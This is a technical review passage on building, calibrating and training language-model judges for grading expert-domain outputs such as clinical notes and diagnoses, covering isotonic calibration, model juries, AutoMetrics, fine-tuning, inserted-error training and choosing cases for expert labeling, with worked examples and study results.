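On the 50 test pairs, the judge matched the reconciled labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.93). The two ophthalmologists' original labels matched them 94% and 80% of the time. The finished judge was therefore good, but Gemini 2.5 Pro might also have done well with an ordinary prompt. Other models did worse with the same prompt, but the optimizer had fitted that prompt to Gemini's mistakes, so the comparison favors Gemini.

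Clinicians can read an optimized prompt and object to its rules, which is an advantage. The final prompt in this study includes some oddly specific rules, probably taken from single training cases, such as one about a patient's plans for surgery on the other eye. It also classifies a change from "two days" to "two weeks" as minor, which many clinicians would dispute for some symptoms.

Buckley and colleagues did compare GEPA with the unoptimized prompt, again using Qwen3-32B, and the results were inconsistent. On questions about managing patients, GEPA lowered agreement with physicians from 72% to 63%. The training data for that task came from only two patient cases. The optimizer learned from one and used the other to choose between prompts, and a prompt that suits one patient may not suit another. Ellis and colleagues had both a stronger model and much more varied examples, and either could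 explain their better result.

### Calibrating the scores

Calibration adjusts a judge's scores without changing the prompt. It is most useful when a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient on a task. The same judge can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, so a correction fitted to one would make scores on the other worse. Buckley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave diagnoses of difficult published cases an average score of 71%, while physicians gave them 88%. On emergency department cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%.

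The simplest correction adds the average gap between the experts' and the judge's scores to every judge score. Isotonic regression can correct low scores by a different amount from high ones. It minimizes the squared error between the calibrated scores and the experts' scores, while ensuring that a higher judge score never leads to a lower calibrated score.

Suppose a judge has scored outputs from 1 to 4, with an equal number of outputs at each score, and a panel of experts has scored the same outputs.

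| Judge's score | Mean panel score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The panel's means rise from 1.5 to 3.2, then fall to 2.8, which breaks the condition. The method pools the last two groups and gives both their average, (3.2 + 2.8) / 2 = 3.0. The sequence 1.5, 3.0, 3.0, 4.4 never falls, so the calculation stops. If 30 outputs had score 2 and 10 had score 3, the pooled value would be (30 × 3.2 + 10 × 2.8) / 40 = 3.1. For a score between two whole numbers, the team can interpolate, so a 3.5 becomes 3.7.

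Calibration fixes severity by moving the judge's scores up or down the scale, but it cannot fix a wrong ranking. If the judge gives one note a 2 and another a 3, the first note's calibrated score can never exceed the second's, even if every expert prefers the first. At most, the two scores become equal, as 2 and 3 did in the table. Calibration uses only the judge's score, so every note scored 2 gets the same calibrated score, whether or not it deserved the 2.

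A calibrated judge can match the expert panel's scores on average and still be useless. If the judge's original scores were unrelated to the panel's, isotonic regression would give nearly every output the panel's overall average. A sensible check is whether the calibrated judge predicts the experts' scores on held-out cases better than that average does.

The labels also need to cover the whole range of quality. Buckley and colleagues warn that a strong model's outputs get mostly high scores, which teach a judge little about poor answers. A calibration curve also needs low scores, because without them its low end is guesswork.

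### A jury of models in South African hospitals

The fullest test of calibration with medical experts is *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), which used real cases from South African public hospitals, with admission records, laboratory results and scans. Pairs of specialists, either internal medicine physicians or pediatricians, studied 300 cases and agreed on their own diagnoses and reasoning. Each pair then scored an AI system's diagnosis of the same case. The pairs also scored 30 diagnoses by the doctors who had treated the patients, for a total of 330 scored diagnoses.

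Panels of experts gave scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions drawn up at admission), the clinical reasoning and the patient's safety under the resulting treatment. The jury was three AI models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all since superseded. Each model scored the same diagnoses on the same scales, and the jury's score was their average. A second set of panels re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses to measure how far human experts agreed with each other.

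The jury was stricter than the panels, scoring on average 0.89 points lower for the diagnosis and 1.27 lower for the differential diagnosis. It rarely gave a 5. But it ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels did, with Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.68. The re-scoring panels' correlations with the original panels were only 0.11 to 0.40, although estimates from 30 cases are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation on the diagnosis score runs from about 0.07 to 0.67.

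A judge that is too strict but ranks well is well suited to calibration. Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic curve for each model and each type of score, 12 in all, and averaged the calibrated scores. They tested the curves by cross-validation, splitting the labeled diagnoses into five parts and correcting each part with curves fitted to the other four.

| Jury compared with the panels | Diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
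|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, raw | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Average gap, calibrated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Typical error, raw | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Typical error, calibrated | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Spearman's correlation, raw | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Spearman's correlation, calibrated | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Weighted kappa, raw | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
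| Weighted kappa, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, which, like the weighted kappa, gives more weight to large gaps. Calibration removed the average gap and reduced the errors but hardly changed the correlations. The typical error is still a full point on a five-point scale, so the calibrated jury is much better for comparing systems over many cases than for judging a single diagnosis.

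Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the judge's average severity. The mean squared error of the raw scores is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. For the diagnosis score, that variance is 1.37² − 0.89² = 1.08, so adding 0.89 to every score would have cut the typical error from 1.37 to about 1.04, compared with 1.00 for the isotonic curves. The results for the other three scores are similar. A team with only a few dozen labels could estimate one such constant far more reliably than a whole curve, and would lose little accuracy if its judge erred in the same way.

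On the 30 diagnoses that everyone scored, the calibrated jury had a smaller typical error relative to the original panels than the re-scoring panels did on all four scores. The jury had an advantage, because it had been calibrated to the original panels' strictness using their scores, while the re-scoring panels had no chance to adjust.

Calibration also brought the jury's ranking of eight diagnosing systems slightly closer to the panels' ranking, raising Kendall's tau from 0.78 to 0.82. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of two scores from one model, but each system's rank depends on its average over many cases, and stretching one part of the scale more than another can change which average is higher.

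Rouillard and colleagues also measured severe errors on diagnoses that the original panel considered dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2). They counted an error as severe when another grader's safety score was at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the re-scoring panels on 16.7%. The researchers estimate a probability of about 96% that the jury's true rate is lower.

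The 16.7% comes from at most two errors, because the re-scoring panels saw only 30 diagnoses and few of those were dangerous. The jury's strictness also helped it on this measure, since a grader that rarely gives high scores will rarely give one to a dangerous diagnosis. Strict grading also causes more false alarms, which the measure does not count. The 4.2% applies to raw scores, so a team that calibrates its judge has to count severe errors again afterwards.

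The three-model jury was no safer than its best member, o3, which had a severe error rate of 3.2% on its own. At least one model misjudged each of eight dangerous diagnoses, and a majority misjudged five of them. Some of the disagreements with the panel were not really model errors. In one, the panel was worried about how doctors would manage a stroke in a young patient, but the jury's input did not include the patient's age. In another, the panel penalized a diagnosis for leaving out tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list.

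**The panel's diagnosis as a reference.** The jury received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning for each case and treated them as correct. The re-scoring panels received the same material. Rouillard and colleagues did not run the jury without this material, so it is unknown how much of the agreement depends on it. The material probably helped a great deal, because comparing two diagnoses is easier than working one out from a patient's records. The results therefore do not show that the jury could grade diagnoses for cases no expert had already diagnosed.

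The team did try a different reference, the diagnoses made by the patients' treating doctors. When the AI systems' diagnoses scored badly for safety against that reference, the specialist panels were also more likely to disagree with the treating doctors. The panels disagreed with them in 137 of the 300 cases, but the team had chosen 54% of the cases for their low scores, so the sample was not random. A low score from the jury can therefore mean that the reference is wrong. Such scores help find doubtful records, but they would unfairly lower a system's grade.

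The jury needs a reference diagnosis, so specialists must still diagnose every new case, which limits the savings. The savings come from reusing each reference to score several AI diagnoses. The jury scored 2,734 diagnoses by ten AI systems, about nine for every case the panels had diagnosed.

### Modeling the gap between people and judges

Isotonic regression uses nothing but the judge's score. Maia Polo and colleagues developed a method called Bridge that can also use features of the output, such as its length. It assumes that people and judge models respond to the same underlying quality, which nobody observes directly, and that the judge's view of it is distorted:

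judge's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Here β describes how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality. Each x is a feature, and its γ is the extra credit or penalty the judge gives that feature compared with people. If γ for length is positive, the judge gives more credit for length than people do.

Fitting the model takes three steps. First, the team finds how likely the judge is to give each score, either from the judge's own output probabilities or by running it many times. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 runs for judges that reasoned before answering. Second, the team converts those probabilities into one underlying score per output. Third, it uses ordered logistic regression, a standard method for ratings with a natural order, to find the β, the γs and the cutoffs between ratings that best predict the human labels.

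The calculation is simple with pass-or-fail labels and no features. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a note passes. Its underlying score is the log of the odds, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If the fitted β is 2 and the human cutoff is 0.5, the human score is 2.2 / 2 = 1.1, which is 0.6 above the cutoff. This converts to a 65% chance that a person would pass the note, so the judge was overconfident.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge using 20 to 320 labels and six judges, including GPT-4.1 and several small open models. One dataset had ratings of model answers against detailed rubrics. In the other, users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, chose between two answers. Averaged over the judges, Bridge predicted the human labels better than the raw judge, even without features. It was never worse than an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities and was clearly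 better on the rubric ratings. None of the labels came from clinicians, lawyers or scientists working in their own field.

Bridge can use the features to change the ranking of outputs as well as the level of their scores, because the features carry information that the judge's score lacks. But most of the improvement came without the features, and a few hundred labels are too few to identify which ones matter. With a tenth of the rubric ratings, or just under 300 labels, the method detected only 14% of the distortions it found in the full dataset.

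A length correction also depends on whose labels it is fitted to. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. In the Rwandan study, however, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewarded length more than clinicians did. The studies differed in both judges and graders, but chatbot users may enjoy long answers more than busy doctors do. A correction fitted to the public's labels could therefore push a medical judge further from the clinicians, so a specialist team needs labels from its own experts to correct for length.

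### Combining several scores

Combining several judges or criteria can also improve a ranking, and labels can show how much weight to give each one. An equally weighted average can be less accurate than the best judge alone. Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a diagnostic reasoning task. The average was close to the physicians' score for 44% of responses, while Gemini alone was close for 68%, because the other two models scored responses much too low.

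*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates both the search for criteria and their weighting. Its four-step method is for teams with fewer than 100 overall verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down, and no explanation of what people liked.

1. **Generate.** A language model writes candidate criteria for the task. The standard setting produces ten single criteria, five fuller rubrics, one judge prompt with examples and one prompt from an optimizer.
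2. **Retrieve.** The method adds a bank of 48 existing metrics from research on language processing, each with a card that describes its purpose and limits. A search program and a language model use the cards to pick the 30 most relevant candidates.
3. **Regress.** Every remaining candidate scores the labeled outputs, and a regression finds the combination that best tracks the human labels.
4. **Report.** The user gets a summary of the chosen metrics, their weights and how well they match the labels, with a warning if the match could easily be due to chance.

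The third step uses partial least squares regression. Let X be a table with one row for each labeled output and one column for each metric, with every column rescaled to the same average and spread. Let y be the list of human labels. The method looks for the set of weights w that solves

maximize cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1

Xw is the weighted total for each output, and cov is its covariance with the labels, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Fixing the length of w prevents the method from increasing the covariance just by making every weight larger. In the solution, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the labels. If one criterion has a correlation of 0.6 and another has 0.3, the first gets twice the weight. The method keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits them again. It then drops any generated criterion with a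 negative weight, since a higher score on a criterion written to reward good work should not lower the total.

Ordinary regression would work poorly here, because 30 overlapping metrics and 80 labels allow many different sets of weights to fit about equally well. Partial least squares avoids this by basing each metric's weight on its own relation to the labels. But two metrics that measure nearly the same thing both get full weight, so the quality they measure counts twice.

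Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human labels for a plain judge, AutoMetrics, and ModernBERT, a small language model they fine-tuned on the labels.

| Task | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
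| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 33.4% over a plain judge, on product descriptions, but the scores it reports, 0.272 and 0.382, work out to a gain of about 40%. Both figures are uncertain because the plain judge's score varied so much between runs that the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On sentence simplification, the gain is small in practical terms. Ignoring ties, AutoMetrics ordered about 66% of pairs the same way people did, compared with about 65% for the plain judge.

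On travel plans, AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini, the smaller of the two models behind its judges, did worse than simply asking that model for a score. The task had just 37 labels for fitting, so few that some of the 30 candidates will match them by luck. Ryan and colleagues suspect that the existing metrics in particular hurt the result. In development tests with Qwen3-32B, the generated criteria did better on this task without those metrics. AutoMetrics now leaves them out by default when a user has fewer than 80 labels.

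The figure of 80 comes from a separate test on three of the tasks, with 5 to 640 labels. Accuracy rose until about 80 labels and then leveled off. Specialist fields may need more, because none of the five tasks used labels from clinicians or lawyers, and each label carries less information when experts often disagree.

Medicine and law also have rare but serious errors, which a regression on 80 labels handles badly. If one note in 80 contains a dangerous dosing error, a criterion for such errors explains little of the variation in the labels and may not be among the final five criteria. Experts should therefore be able to restore a criterion regardless of its weight. *AutoMetrics* also recommends human review, mainly to remove metrics that match the labels by accident.

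The weights also depend on the model behind the judges. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model did worse when another model ran them, so a team that upgrades its judge has to refit the weights. It also has to refit any calibration curve, which describes how severely one model grades with one prompt. The team can reuse its expert labels, and refitting the weights or the curve takes little beyond computing time.

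The fine-tuned ModernBERT did poorly, with a tau below 0.1 on four of the five tasks. It is far smaller than Qwen3-32B and had to learn what people wanted almost entirely from the labels, whereas a large judge can already apply a written criterion. This is a good reason not to train a small model on so few labels, but it is weak evidence about how much the same labels could help a large one.

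## When does it pay to train the judge's own weights?

Training changes the judge's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, while prompt changes and calibration leave them unchanged. Training can teach the judge things that correcting its scores cannot, such as ranking two notes in the order experts prefer. It can also introduce mistakes that are hard to find, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a clinician can read a prompt.

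Few healthcare teams train their judges. Li, Li and colleagues found that 10 of 134 studies used fine-tuning and 5 used distillation, which trains a judge on another model's judgments.

### What each route needs from experts

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an output and the rubric, then trains it to give the expert's grade. For each example, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln p(expert's grade)

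where p is the probability that the model gives to that grade. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.51. Experts have to supply a grade for every training example, and a careless grade affects the weights as much as a careful one.

Preference optimization trains on pairs of judgments of the same output, one good and one bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the version in the studies below, compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point:

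loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_good / q_good) − ln(p_bad / q_bad)])

p is the trained model's probability for a judgment, and q is the frozen copy's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the good judgment becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Experts usually supply only the good judgments and the team constructs the bad ones, so the judge learns to avoid the mistakes the team thought of.

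Distillation trains a judge on the judgments of a stronger model. It needs no expert grades for training, but the new judge also learns the stronger model's errors, and experts still have to label a test set.

Any of these routes can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. Adapters greatly reduce the computing resources needed for training, but they do not improve poor labels.

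### Fine-tuning on physicians' scores

Croxford and colleagues also trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Mixtral 8×22B, on the physicians' scores for the 160 development summaries.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, each example contained one physician's scores for a summary, so the training data included conflicting grades wherever physicians disagreed. The team repeated some examples so that all seven physicians carried equal weight.

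The second stage used DPO to try to make the judge less lenient. The preferred judgment was the physicians' median score on each attribute, and the rejected judgment was those same scores with one point added to each.

| Judge | Training | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Median gap from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.36 | −0.05 | −2 |
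| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | None | 0.73 | 0.43 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.75 | 0.46 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | None | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0 |
| o3-mini, five examples in the prompt | None | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0 |

Training improved Llama a great deal, but it still scored well below the prompted models. One of these, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, also ran on the hospital's own servers, so switching to a larger open model would have helped more than training the small one. Mixtral's gain was tiny compared with the uncertainty in its score. The two stages took 24 and 60 hours per run on two high-end H100 processors.

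This study's version of the intraclass correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between the judge's scores and the physicians'. Mixtral typically scored a point too high both before and after training, which lowers its alpha but not its intraclass correlation. DPO therefore failed to correct the leniency it was meant to, at least in Mixtral.

Llama's result is odd for a different reason. After fine-tuning, its scores were typically two points too low, so it didn't need training against high scores. DPO still closed the gap, perhaps because the physicians' medians were a clearer target than seven sets of conflicting scores. The rejected judgments were all too generous, and where the median was already 5, there was no higher score to reject. Including judgments that were too harsh would have been a sensible precaution.

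The trained Mixtral also did better on a task it had not trained on, grading lists of patients' diagnoses. Its intraclass correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.71 for o3-mini. The test had only 31 summaries and the confidence intervals overlap, but the result suggests that training on one rubric did not make the judge worse at using another.

### Inserting known errors

A team can also create training examples by putting errors into correct texts, since it then knows roughly what grade each text deserves. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method that uses this idea to train judges to check medical text against its source. Physicians helped define the four risk levels but graded none of the training data. Texts with no risk or low risk count as safe, and those with moderate or high risk count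 as unsafe.

For each source, such as chest X-ray findings, the method starts with a clean output, such as a summary. GPT-4o then writes a version with errors of a randomly chosen severity. Low-severity errors should be unlikely to influence a clinical decision, while high-severity errors should be likely to make the decision unsafe.

GPT-4o next acts as a validator and grades both versions against the source. A filter keeps the examples on which the validator's grades are consistent with the requested severity:

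consistency = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

Here δ is the requested severity (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1), a is the validator's grade for the clean version, and b is its grade for the corrupted one. Aali and colleagues kept examples with a consistency of at least 0.9.

Suppose the request was for moderate errors, so δ is 0.67, and the validator correctly scores the clean version 0. If it scores the corrupted version 0.67, the consistency is 1. If it misses the errors entirely and scores that version 0, the consistency is 0.85 and the example drops out. But if it scores that version 0.33, the consistency is 0.96 and the example stays.

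The new judge trains on the validator's grades, so the last example would teach it that a text with moderate errors is low-risk. The filter removes large disagreements but keeps those of one level, including disagreements between low and moderate risk, the distinction that determines whether a physician has to review the text.

The filter also cannot catch a mistake that GPT-4o makes both when inserting an error and when grading it. If GPT-4o wrongly classifies a changed dose as harmless, it will probably insert the change as a low-risk error and then grade it as one. When the validator misses a serious error altogether, the filter removes the example, even though these subtle errors are the ones a judge most needs to learn.

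Of 2,000 sources, 1,131 passed the filter. The team used them to train three small open models with QLoRA, as well as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, three of which were absent from the training data. The table gives each judge's results before and after training.

| Judge | F1, four risk levels | F1, unsafe outputs | Sensitivity, unsafe outputs |
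|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% → 42.9% | 15.3% → 80.9% | 8.6% → 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 46.5% | 68.8% → 80.4% | 67.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% → 52.7% | 80.0% → 82.3% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4% → 54.0% | 80.9% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 58.7% | 85.8% → 84.9% | 83.5% → 79.2% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in average F1 from 66% to 83% for separating safe from unsafe outputs. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which flagged almost nothing before training. Without it, the average rises only from 79% to 83%. The starting average was also very low. About 56% of the test outputs were unsafe, so a judge that flagged every output would have scored about 71%.

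After training, GPT-4o was slightly worse at this decision and missed more unsafe outputs, although the change is small and chance may explain part of it. A hospital wanting a safety check would have had no reason to use the trained version.

The results on the four risk levels are better evidence for the method. Every model improved, and the trained Qwen3-4B scored higher than a prompted Llama 3.3 70B (48.0%) and close to prompted GPT-4o (54.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (54.2%). Filtering the training data also helped Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 42.9% when trained on the filtered data and 33.4% when trained on all of it. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was only 1.6 points.

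It is unclear whether the judges learned to find errors in general or mainly the kind GPT-4o inserts. The test outputs came from the same instructions, so about three quarters of them were supposed to contain inserted errors. However, the texts also contained natural mistakes, and the physicians graded what they saw regardless of the instructions. On MEDEC, a separate benchmark of medical errors, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% but GPT-4o mini's only from 53.3% to 54.4%. A team using this method should therefore test its judge on errors that real systems have made.

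### Writing out the reasons for a verdict

An expert who picks the better of two answers often leaves no explanation. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models supply one through discussion. Three models first compare the answers separately. If they disagree, they read one another's assessments and may change their verdicts. If they still disagree, another model decides. The discussion becomes a training example only if its verdict matches the human label.

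The team started with 20,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and 8,500 discussions passed this test. They trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, to write the whole discussion, including all three evaluators' parts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts, for changes of position that led to a correct verdict, for skipping unnecessary discussion and for following the format.

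The last stage adapts the judge to a new field. The panel discusses a few hundred labeled cases from that field, and the team trains an adapter on the 200 to 500 discussions that reach the right verdict. This takes about five minutes per task on eight H200 processors.

| Benchmark | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, math and coding) | 74.5% | 77.9% |
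| RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench (small differences in content) | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE (human preferences in several languages) | 45.6% | 46.7% |

Qian and colleagues tested the judge on these general benchmarks, not against panels of clinicians, lawyers or scientists. Some of the adaptation data had only correct answers, so another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote incorrect ones. Choosing between a correct answer and a deliberately incorrect one may be much easier than choosing between two plausible clinic notes.

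Adding the written reasons to the labels seems to help. With labels alone in the first stage of training, Qwen3-14B scored 76.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.6% with one model's reasoning and 83.8% with panel discussions. On RewardBench, scores ranged only from 87.8% to 89.5%.

The figure of 200 to 500 understates the number of labels a team would need, because it counts only cases where the panel reached the right verdict. At the panel's success rate on Chatbot Arena, 200 usable discussions would take about 470 labels. The rate might be higher in a field with clearer answers, or lower in one where the panel's models are weak.

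A correct verdict can also rest on wrong reasoning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The panel compares two short programs and rightly prefers the second. It argues mainly that the first program mishandles negative numbers, but that program explicitly excludes them. The real flaw is a different missing check, which two of the three evaluators initially dismiss as redundant. This discussion passes the filter because the verdict is right, so a judge trained on it would also learn the false reason.

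The filter has another drawback in specialist fields. If a clinician rejects a note for a reason that none of the panel's models notice, the panel will probably reach the wrong verdict and the filter will drop the case. The judge would then train mostly on cases the models could already decide, and miss those where the expert had the most to teach. A team could ask its experts to explain their verdicts on the discarded cases in a sentence or two, which would take more of their time only where the models had failed.

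### Does medical pre-training help?

Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 43 used judges without medical specialization, even though models with extra training on medical text seem a natural choice for medical work.

Aali and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, testing Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, both with 27 billion parameters and no further training. MedGemma had an average F1 of 48.2% on the four risk levels, compared with 45.9% for Gemma 3. MedGemma did better on five of the six tasks and worse on checking Spanish translations. Its advantage is small, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B beat both models after training on the judging task.

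MedGemma did badly in the German hospital audit by Pakull and colleagues. With explicit rules in the prompt, it found 13% of the clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, while the best judge, Qwen3-235B, found 90%. It was also the judge most biased toward AI-written discharge summaries. When the order of two summaries changed, MedGemma switched its choice to the AI-written one in 32% of cases and to the human-written one in 2%.

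The audit did not include the ordinary Gemma 3, and some of the other judges were far larger, so the medical training may not be the cause. In the Rwandan study, MedGemma matched clinicians on more criteria than GPT-5 did. Medical pre-training may help a judge a little, but knowing medicine and grading well are different skills, so a team should choose between models by testing them on its own labels.

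### How many labels has training needed?

The strongest result from a small number of expert labels comes from Buckley and colleagues. They built their judge, PrecepTron, by fine-tuning an open model on a few physician-scored examples for each clinical reasoning task. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, and it matched or beat much larger frontier models that were given only the published rubrics. On one task, 93 scored responses from just two patient cases were enough to improve the judge.

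That is encouraging because the same study found that automatic prompt rewriting could make a judge worse when the training data covered only two patients. Part of PrecepTron's advantage may come from learning to match physicians' strictness, which calibration can also achieve. A team should therefore compare a trained judge with a frontier model calibrated on the same labels.

| Study | Training route | Labels used in training | Result |
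|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 93 physician-scored responses for one task | Better judge on that task |
| Croxford and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 160 summaries scored by a panel of seven physicians | Large gain for Llama 3.1 8B, almost none for Mixtral 8×22B |
| Aali and colleagues | Distillation with inserted errors | No physician grades, 1,131 filtered sources | Large gains for small models, mixed for GPT-4o |
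| Qian and colleagues | Adapter trained on written discussions | 200 to 500 usable labels per benchmark, not from specialist panels | Gains of 1.1 to 3.5 points |

These counts are what the studies used, and smaller numbers might have worked. They also leave out test labels, such as the 840 outputs that physicians graded for Aali and colleagues. Qian and colleagues' judge had already trained on 8,500 general examples before it saw any from a new field, so a team starting with an ordinary model should not expect the same gains from a few hundred examples.

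None of the four studies trained or tested its judge on grades from lawyers or from scientists outside medicine. Error insertion should also work for legal tasks that have a source text, such as summarizing contracts, where a model could change a deadline or remove an exception. It would work less well for the disputed Thai exam essays. Removing a citation to the decisive section is easy, but the examiners disagreed on how many points to deduct for that, so the correct grade for the altered essay would be unclear.

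### Training a judge or prompting a frontier model

The usual arguments for a trained judge are privacy, lower cost and a version that does not change. Li, Li and colleagues say the drawback is somewhat lower agreement than frontier models achieve.

Privacy matters most where the law or a hospital's policy keeps patient records off outside servers. That is a reason to run an open model locally, but the model may not need training. Privacy rules also don't always exclude hosted models. Croxford and colleagues, for example, ran o3-mini on patient notes in a secure cloud environment that complied with US health privacy law.

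An open model also stays the same for as long as the team keeps the file, whether or not the team has trained it. A company can withdraw or replace a commercial model, and the team then has to test its judge again and refit any calibration.

Croxford and colleagues' o3-mini judge costs 5 cents per evaluation. At that price, grading 1,000 notes costs $50, far less than the staff time needed to train a judge. Grading a million notes a week would cost $50,000 a week, and a small local judge starts to look attractive. Aali and colleagues suggest using small judges for routine checks and sending difficult cases to a frontier model.

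Training also makes a judge harder to change, so it suits a rubric that has already settled. When experts revise a criterion, a team can edit a prompted judge's instructions the same day, but with a trained judge it may have to relabel its examples and train again. Until then, the old standard may persist in the weights even if the prompt states the new one.

For most teams with a few hundred labels, a current frontier model with a good rubric and calibrated scores is a better first choice than training. The studies here used models that are now outdated, and stronger models generally gained less from training than weak ones. Training makes more sense when the judge has to run locally or at very high volume, the rubric is stable, and the best open model the team can run still falls short of the team's experts on held-out cases.

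## Which cases should the experts label?

Whether a team prompts, calibrates or trains its judge, the cases its experts should label depend on what the labels are for. To improve the judge, experts should label the cases it would learn the most from. To evaluate it, they should label a representative sample of all cases, including the easy ones. To catch dangerous outputs once the judge is in use, they should read the outputs most likely to cause harm. Labels collected for one purpose can seriously mislead a team that uses them for another.

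### Choosing cases to improve the judge

Active learning, also called active sampling, means choosing cases to label by what they would teach a model. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the team labels a few cases, updates the model, uses it to pick the most informative unlabeled cases, and repeats until the budget runs out. Most selection rules favor cases the model is unsure about, cases unlike those already labeled, or a mix of both.

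The most informative cases to label depend on the task. In *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that finds sentences in court opinions that explain what a legal term means. Many sentences containing the term only cite the statute, so the team ranked the sentences with a model trained on earlier labels and treated those that looked most useful as the best candidates for annotation.

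Sending experts the cases the judge is least certain about can waste labels in fields where experts disagree. A judge may give pass and fail equal probability because it cannot yet predict experts' verdicts, or because it correctly predicts that half of the experts would pass the output and half would fail it. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Having ten more examiners grade the disputed Thai essays would probably have left the judge's prediction of the next examiner's grade as uncertain as before.

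Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a small statistical model. The unknown quantity is the share of all qualified experts who would pass an output. The model represents its belief about that share as a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible shares. The belief starts at the judge's own prediction, and a number called trust sets how many expert labels that prediction is worth. New labels are simply added on:

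pass total = trust × predicted pass share + expert passes

fail total = trust × predicted fail share + expert fails

The best estimate of the pass share is m, the pass total divided by T, where T is the sum of the two totals. The variance of the belief is m(1 − m) / (T + 1), so it shrinks as labels accumulate.

Suppose the judge predicts a 50/50 split between pass and fail on two notes, and we trust each prediction as much as five expert labels. Experts have labeled note A ten times, with five passes and five fails, so its pass and fail totals are each 2.5 + 5 = 7.5. T is then 15, and the variance is 0.25 / 16 = 0.016. Note B has no labels, so its totals are each 2.5, T is 5, and the variance is 0.25 / 6 = 0.042.

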